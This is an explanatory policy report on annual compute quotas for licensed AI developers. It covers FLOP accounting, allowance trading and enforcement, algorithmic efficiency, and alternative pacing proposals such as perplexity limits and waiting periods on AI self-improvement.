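# Compute quotas for licensed AI developers: setting, dividing, trading and enforcing them

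## What a compute quota is and how one would work

A compute quota is a limit on how much computation an AI developer may use to train models in a given period, usually a year. The government sets a cap on the total for all developers, and each developer receives or buys a share of it. Fisheries regulators divide a season's catch among fishing companies in this way, and environmental regulators divide a year's emissions among power stations and factories. For AI, the idea appears only in a few papers and essays, which leave most of the details unspecified.

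### Training compute and why developers use more of it

To train a model, a developer runs data through it on specialised chips, often thousands of them, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) a little at a time until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed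 for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 190 billion billion operations.

Developers use more compute every year because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have fitted equations, called scaling laws, in which a model's error falls smoothly as its compute, data and parameters grow. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, although some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests score answers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The price of computation fell more slowly, so training became much more expensive.

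Better methods also improve models by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. At the estimated rate, a developer that used 10^26 FLOP in each of two successive years would have about three times as much effective compute in the second year as in the first.

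A quota counts physical operations because a regulator can meter them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives further practical reasons for regulating compute. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, only a few firms can make the chips, and a government can withhold hardware from a user in a way it cannot withhold data or algorithms.

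### Threshold, ceiling and quota

Writers on the subject use "compute cap" for several different rules, and the differences matter for everything that a regulator then has to do.

A threshold is an amount of compute above which duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider that does these things may exceed 10^25 FLOP by any amount and as often as it likes. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and picks out models for closer examination. A fixed threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models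 above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165.

A per-run ceiling forbids any single training run above a set size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a similar regime, in which inference (running finished models for users) stays legal. A per-run ceiling does not limit how many permitted runs a developer carries out.

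A quota limits the total compute a developer's runs may use over a period. The closest published definition is Barnett's "FLOP cap", a budget of operations an actor may use before the budget resets; his example is 10^21 FLOP a month. The regulator could enforce it by allocating time on central cloud computers, or through mechanisms on the chips that count operations and stop at the limit. Barnett distinguishes this from a hardware cap, which restricts the chips an actor may own. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would allow five of NVIDIA's H100 chips or sixteen of the older A100s, regardless of how the owner used them.

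Some proposals apply further upstream, to hardware production. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, has countries cap their total production of chips and robots. In the passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), governments auction production permits and companies trade them freely. These permits limit how fast the stock of hardware grows, but not how much of it any one company uses for training.

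The rules can give different results for the same developer. Suppose a developer plans one run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP and thirty runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, for a total of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

- A threshold of 10^25 attaches duties to all thirty-one models and stops none of them.
- A ceiling of 10^26 stops the large run and lets the thirty others go ahead.
- A quota of 1.5 × 10^27 forces the developer to give up a quarter of its plan, but the choice is its own. It could keep the large run and drop thirteen of the smaller ones.

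As the last case shows, a quota limits total compute but does little to limit the size of the largest model, because a developer can use its whole allocation on a single training run. A regulator worried mainly about the most capable model would also need a ceiling on compute per run.

### Five licensees under one cap

Quotas need identifiable holders, and a licensing regime supplies them by requiring developers to get the regulator's permission to train models above some threshold. Every licensee works under the same rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national rules of this kind could include risk assessments and approval before training, reports on data-centre use, and a further check before release. Licensing leaves several companies competing, unlike plans to merge frontier training into one joint project. The regulator can make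 a quota a condition of each licence and suspend the licence of a company that exceeds it. Developers that train only models below the threshold need no licence and hold no quota.

Five fictional licensees, A to E, would together use 10^28 FLOP a year on training if there were no limit. The regulator sets the cap at 8 × 10^27, a cut of one fifth. The last column shows each licensee's quota if the regulator reduces everyone's use by the same proportion, which is one of several ways to divide a cap.

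| Licensee | Yearly use without a limit (FLOP) | The same in H100 chip-years | Quota after an equal cut (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^27 | 320,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| B | 3 × 10^27 | 240,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| C | 1.5 × 10^27 | 120,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| D | 1 × 10^27 | 80,000 | 0.8 × 10^27 |
| E | 0.5 × 10^27 | 40,000 | 0.4 × 10^27 |
| Total | 10 × 10^27 | 800,000 | 8 × 10^27 |

These magnitudes are realistic. Kumar and Manning estimate that training the notable models of 2023 took a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. They expect total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year. If training compute grew at the same rate, the total for notable models would be roughly 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

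The cap of 8 × 10^27 FLOP equals about 640,000 chip-years of H100 use. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, but chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each chip performs roughly 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP per year.

A licensee uses the same number of chip-years whether it runs 100,000 chips for a year or 200,000 for six months. If the chips were twice as fast, 320,000 of them running all year would exhaust the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Training under the cap would occupy about 3 per cent of them by simple count, although the chips differ in speed and many of them serve users or run experiments. Whether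 a quota should also count those other uses depends on how the rules define covered compute.

### One compliance year

Christoph (2026) outlines a compute quota scheme in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a short World Economic Forum article. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the compute available for them in each period. Developers obtain tradeable permits in units of compute, and the regulator enforces the limit through random audits and escalating penalties. Christoph gives no timetable, but the well-established yearly cycle of emissions trading would fit. Suppose one permit, or allowance, covers 10^24 FLOP, which is 80 chip-years on an H100.

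Before the year begins, the regulator announces the cap of 8 × 10^27 FLOP and creates 8,000 allowances, the only ones it will issue for that year. It credits them to accounts in an electronic registry: 3,200 to A, 2,400 to B, 1,200 to C, 800 to D and 400 to E.

Licensees count the operations they use in training during the year. Cloud providers already log customers' use by the chip-hour, as Christoph points out, and chip-hours can be converted into operations once the chip's type and utilisation are known. If A runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and owes about 310 allowances. A run that starts in November and ends in February would use allowances from both years, in proportion to the operations performed in each.

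After the year ends, each licensee reports its compute use, an independent auditor checks the report, and the licensee surrenders one allowance for every 10^24 FLOP it used. The regulator cancels the surrendered allowances. Suppose C and D used exactly their quotas, B used 2,350 allowances' worth of compute, and E used 330. B then has 50 allowances to spare and E has 70. A exceeded its quota and owes 3,300 allowances but holds only 3,200.

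If the scheme permits trade, A can buy the missing hundred allowances from B and E, and nobody has broken the law. The five licensees have used 7,980 allowances' worth between them, so the total is within the cap even though A exceeded its original quota. If trade is unlawful, or if A cannot find a seller, the regulator penalises the shortfall. A fine alone would let a rich company exceed the limit by paying. Emissions schemes therefore commonly also deduct the missing allowances from the next year's allocation, which would leave A with 3,100 if its quota stayed the same.

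Christoph adds a safety multiplier, which ordinary emissions permits lack. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would raise or lower the number of allowances it owes per unit of compute. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would surrender 80 allowances for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and one with a multiplier of 1.2 would surrender 120. This rewards spending on safety, but it also loosens the link between allowances and physical compute. If all five licensees earned a multiplier of 0.8, the 8,000 allowances would cover 10^28 FLOP, the same amount they would have used with no cap. A regulator that wanted both multipliers and a firm limit on total compute would have to issue fewer allowances as the average multiplier fell, or set the multipliers so that they averaged one across all the compute used.

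### What the law contained in late 2026

Existing laws use compute thresholds. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has applied since August 2025. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked it on taking office. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold. The state's later frontier law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

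Congress is weighing federal rules that would displace these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 and described in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. An earlier discussion draft of the bill proposed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

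Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that the draft sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and would in time catch much smaller companies. That dispute is about which developers should carry the duties, not how much compute a developer may use in a year. As of early November 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have adopted or formally proposed a per-developer quota.

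Researchers have given quotas little more attention than legislators have. Koopmanschap and Barten catalogue the enforcement policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training, two would license developers or users, and two would cap chip production. None of the policies they list would limit one developer's total compute use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market in compute allowances, but it covers inference and is meant to make AI more efficient, lower the cost of entering the market, and reduce environmental harm.

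## Deciding whether a compute quota fits the risk

A compute quota fits a risk only if using less compute makes the harm less likely or gives people more time to prepare for it. Compute is easier to meter and police than data or algorithms, but limiting it only indirectly limits what AI systems can do, so the value of a quota depends on how closely capability follows compute.

### How closely capability follows compute

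*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested the link between compute and AI capability using the time horizon. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute grew exponentially over the same period, but so did many other things, so the trend alone cannot show how much compute contributed.

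To isolate the effect of compute, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in size and compute. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, one common slope on logarithmic scales explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families. The figure rose to 95 per cent after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data.

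They estimate a slope of about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37 per cent if methods stay the same. A cut of one fifth, as in the example of the five licensees, would shorten it by about 10 per cent. They do not consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

### Efficiency gains under a fixed cap

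AI methods improve each year. Barnett cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from their own data. Anthropic's chief executive put the yearly fall in cost at roughly fourfold in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. Dividing out the yearly gain in computation per dollar, which Barnett puts at about 1.3-fold, leaves roughly threefold for better methods.

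These estimates agree well, but they describe years in which people did nearly all the research. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The current rate of efficiency growth may therefore be above three.

Even if better methods raised efficiency only threefold a year, they would make up for a one-fifth cut in compute in about two and a half months. A cap would still slow growth in effective compute, because without one the amount of compute would grow as well. If compute rose 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning expect for AI compute as a whole, and efficiency rose threefold, effective compute would grow about twelvefold a year. Under a cap fixed at 8 × 10^27 FLOP, it would grow only threefold. After two years, the five licensees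 would have about a twentieth of the effective compute they would have had with no limit, but nine times as much as when the cap began. To hold effective compute steady, the regulator would have to lower the cap every year.

More efficient training also undermines the licence that the quota depends on. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in just over two years. If the licensing threshold were 10^25, developers without a licence or quota could then train it. A quota is therefore a poor fit for harms that follow once a fixed level of capability becomes widely available, such as help with making a biological weapon. It fits better when the danger is that new frontier capabilities arrive faster than people can study them.

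Anthropic's proposed framework for federal law would first cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. It would later move to criteria based on capability, because the compute needed for dangerous models will probably fall, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating models. A regulator could combine this with a quota by licensing companies according to their research spending and then counting their compute, but a small developer with an unusually efficient method would still escape regulation.

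### Whether a cap would also slow better methods

The calculation above assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might also slow that improvement.

Barnett estimated how much compute past improvements had required. He traced the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and in their predecessors. He found 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each, he used the original paper to estimate the number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind most language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and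 needed only brief tests. Some of those tests needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for training a model across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

He then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under caps of different sizes. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. But among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, which is one allowance in the example scheme. E, the smallest licensee, holds 400.

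Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and many of the later tests that show whether a method still works in a large model. Developing the methods therefore took more compute than the figures show. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. The count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer.

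Whitfill and colleagues start from a different premise, that compute for experiments is what holds back better methods. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency grows according to the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a period of adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute, the horizon grows in proportion to total compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Adding human researchers to the model changes this only slightly: the same slowdown in compute then reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent.

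In OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. With this forecast, the model projects that AI agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

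If a fixed cap held compute flat, Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that capability growth would gradually fall towards zero, whereas Barnett's data suggest that methods would keep improving for years, because the experiments fit easily under any cap that still allows frontier training. The effect of a cap therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are enough. The rising costs that Barnett found, and the failed and large-scale experiments missing from his data, suggest that compute matters more to research than his count of innovations implies. But neither paper includes observations of developers working under a cap, and the delays of several years depend on an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues themselves call contestable.

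That assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without additional compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Anthropic instead expects available compute to determine the pace of progress almost entirely once models can fully improve themselves. If Anthropic is right, a quota would constrain progress most at that stage, provided that it also covered the compute used to run the AI systems doing the research. But a quota would fail in the case that most worries its supporters if a software-only singularity is possible.

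### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers also improve models after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Each attempt may run to thousands of words, so this can use a great deal of compute without making the model larger. A finished model can also do better by working longer on a question. It writes out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, and can try several solutions or check its work with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capability and risk come increasingly from the software around a model and the compute used to run it.

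OpenAI's figures give some idea of the size of the effect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that the company's measure of pre-training quality hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also warns that a change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the comparison. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

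A rule based on the size of pre-training runs would have missed most of that progress. An annual quota works better because it can count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. But unless the rules also cover inference, licensee A could use up its allowances in September and still run its best model ten times as long on every hard problem for the rest of the year.

### A waiting period before models help build their successors

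In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed other ways to slow AI development, which act more directly on capability or on the research process than compute quotas do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a rule that paces the frontier as a whole.

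Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes Amodei's proposed speed limit, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety work.

A waiting period limits how often one generation of models can contribute to the next. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four generations a year could each build on the last, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The rule would have little effect on a company that took a year over each model, but a large effect on one whose AI systems had shortened the cycle to weeks. It does not limit how much compute goes into each generation or how much more capable each one is. A quota limits the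 compute for a year's models, but not how soon a company can use one of them to develop the next.

A meter on a chip can't show whether a model is helping to design its successor, so someone would have to examine the company's internal records. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, who would have access similar to that of employees, are the obvious candidates. Researchers could get around the rule by using the previous model, which might be only slightly worse. A company could also improve a model in small steps and argue that none of them created a new frontier model. The exemption for safety work would cause disputes too, because a tool that finds faults in a model's training can make the next model more capable as well as safer.

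Amodei's fifth rule would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Such a rule could stop a dangerous model even if its developer had plenty of allowances left.

### Common limits on perplexity

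In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for the tokens that actually follow:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

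where N is the number of tokens in the test text. Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower scores mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported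 the approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, adding that the limits should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

Efficiency gains would weaken a compute quota but not a limit on perplexity, because a better training method lowers a model's perplexity just as additional compute does. A developer can also track perplexity during training and stop when it reaches the agreed value, although it cannot know in advance exactly how much compute that will take.

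The main weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity. A developer at the limit could keep its base model unchanged and spend more on reinforcement learning. No one knows the lowest possible perplexity score, either. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence, which would make it hard to space the limits sensibly.

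Verification would also be difficult, because scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible in favourable conditions. According to thezvi, its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, but Microsoft divided text the same way as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use the data. A general scheme would need an independent body with a secret test set, since a developer that knew the test could train its model to do badly on it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

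### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers to change what developers work on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if pacing becomes necessary, the government should first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. Incentives would then encourage companies past that point to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A company's total compute could stay the same.

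To verify this, the government would need to know what each research team was doing, and developers do not have to disclose most of that information. The FRONTIER Act would help a little by requiring confidential reports on catastrophic risks from the internal use of frontier models, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies could still relabel their projects, and it is hard to see what incentive would outweigh the value of being first to automate AI research.

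The same paper says any intervention should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. A quota does badly by that standard because it applies regardless of what a training run is for. Competition would also push most companies to protect their most capable model and drop smaller projects, which may be safer and more useful. A per-run ceiling or an exemption for safety research would reduce this problem, although an exemption would give companies a reason to relabel their work here too.

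### Lost benefits and rivals who do not slow down

Any effective limit on AI development will delay benefits as well as harms. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for speed is that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue AI agents, but Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Altman accepts that pacing slows progress and thinks the safety is worth the delay, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that badly designed rules could do. A quota on training partly addresses the objection about delayed benefits, because people can still use existing models.

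Some critics think slowing AI development is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A quota would only delay such AI, since a company with enough time and better methods would eventually build it within the limit.

Competition between domestic companies is easier to deal with. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did real harm to its competitive position, and that the company did not know whether others were following comparable standards. A quota binds every licensee, so a cautious company does not fall behind by obeying it. But a quota may also protect the existing leaders from newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, arguing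 that incumbents get to write the rules when those rules are aimed at companies with large legal teams.

Foreign competition is the harder problem. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies keep a lead that lets them be careful. Barnett's results weaken this argument, because he finds that rival states probably already have enough hardware to keep improving their methods. Export controls may do more to restrict the size of their training runs.

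The American lead over China also limits how strict a national quota could be. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he describes Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. A quota that delayed American progress by four or seven years, like the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled, would use up that lead several times over unless China slowed down too. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. A quota would make this easier to show than the other brakes would, because foreign inspectors could check chips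 and electricity use without access to a company's research records or private test data.

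## Choosing what to count against the quota

Covered compute is the computation for which a licensee must surrender allowances. The regulator has to define it before setting a cap, because developers will shift work to whatever the definition leaves out. No jurisdiction appears to have written a definition for this purpose. The closest precedents are the European Union's rules for estimating how much compute went into a single model.

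### Operations or chip-hours

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their top speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models,

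C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The two methods often disagree. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 pairs of estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4-fold. It recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. This precision is good enough for a threshold, where tenfold differences matter and the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent, but not for a quota. A licensee that could pick the lower of two estimates 1.4-fold apart would reduce the compute counted against its quota by 29 per cent, which is more than the one-fifth cut the example cap imposes.

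Counting chip-hours would avoid arguments about utilisation, but a licensee would use up as many allowances for an idle chip as for a busy one. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent, so one developer could perform three times as many operations as another for the same number of allowances. Developers would have a strong reason to buy the fastest chips and keep them busy. If the regulator counted operations instead, developers would have a reason to understate their utilisation. As a compromise, the regulator could convert logged chip-hours to operations, assuming 60 per cent utilisation unless the licensee can prove a lower figure.

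### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can work with numbers 32, 16 or 8 bits long. Shorter numbers are less exact, but each halving of their length lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. If a quota counted only chip-hours, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training would get about twice as many operations from the same quota.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because precision only slightly affects the ability of models trained with the same number of operations. Under this rule, 8-bit training saves time and money but uses as many allowances as training at higher precision. A discount for low precision would let developers train more under the same cap. A licensee could still cheat by training in 8-bit but reporting the chips' 16-bit top speed, which would halve its apparent use.

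More radical designs are harder to count. BitNet, a type of language model with one-bit parameters, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula above might fall to about 0.16 for such models. However, they derive this figure from energy use, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. If a regulator accepted the lower figure, a developer could train a model on about 38 times as much data for the same number of allowances.

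### One model or one developer's year

The EU applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to each model separately, which gives developers a reason to spread their work over several models that each stay below it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a similar exemption in a quota scheme would leave up to 333 allowances' worth of further training uncounted, compared with licensee E's quota of 400 for the whole year.

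An annual quota should instead count all the operations each developer performs in the year, whichever model they go into. The rules for commonly controlled firms would determine which firms count as one developer. Yearly accounting also avoids counting old work twice. If A fine-tunes a model it trained last year, it owes allowances only for the fine-tuning.

The regulator would still need a separate compute total for each model, including compute used in earlier years, to apply the licensing threshold and any per-run ceiling. Much of the disagreement over what to count comes from rules designed for these per-model totals.

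### Two existing sets of rules

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposes hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI models, and explains in an appendix how to count it. The count starts with a "compute causal graph" of every computation that could have changed a model's output if its result had been different, and includes doubtful cases. If another AI system produced some of the training data, the graph also includes the compute behind that system, and so on back to a point where a person made a significant change to the input. The total for a fine-tuned model therefore includes the compute of the model it started from, and the total for a distilled model includes that of the larger model it was distilled from. Trials that people judged and discarded do not count.

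Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions that the Commission may change as technology develops. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it is probably referring to the same text, since it describes the same basic criterion of 10^23 FLOP.

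In their study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues suggest a simpler test. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Activity | Aguirre | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
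| Training a separate reward model | Yes, by implication | No | Usually not |
| Failed runs and experiments | Not if people discarded them | Not if only people learned from them | No |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, with the generator's own training | Yes, unless the data are public | Not if other models could reuse the data |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Yes | No | No |

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

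If a quota covered only pre-training, developers would move compute into later stages. This would once have made little difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, used about 20 per cent of its compute budget after pre-training.

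The rules also have to count all the compute used in reinforcement learning, because generating a model's attempts at a problem can take far more compute than adjusting its parameters afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of this compute.

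Many developers also train a reward model to score the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train it. In a quota scheme, this exclusion would encourage developers to build very large reward models, because better scoring can improve the final model without using any allowances.

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of arithmetic as pre-training. If fine-tuning were exempt from the quota, a developer could stop pre-training early and call the rest fine-tuning. Counting it adds little to the compute total of a company that only makes small adjustments to models.

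### Failed runs and experiments

A developer might train four models with 4 × 10^26 FLOP each and keep the best. If discarded runs don't count against the quota, it owes 400 allowances instead of 1,600. It could also declare a run a failure after learning everything useful from it. Counting discarded or failed runs prevents both, but it makes ambitious designs riskier, and a company can lose allowances as well as time to a hardware fault.

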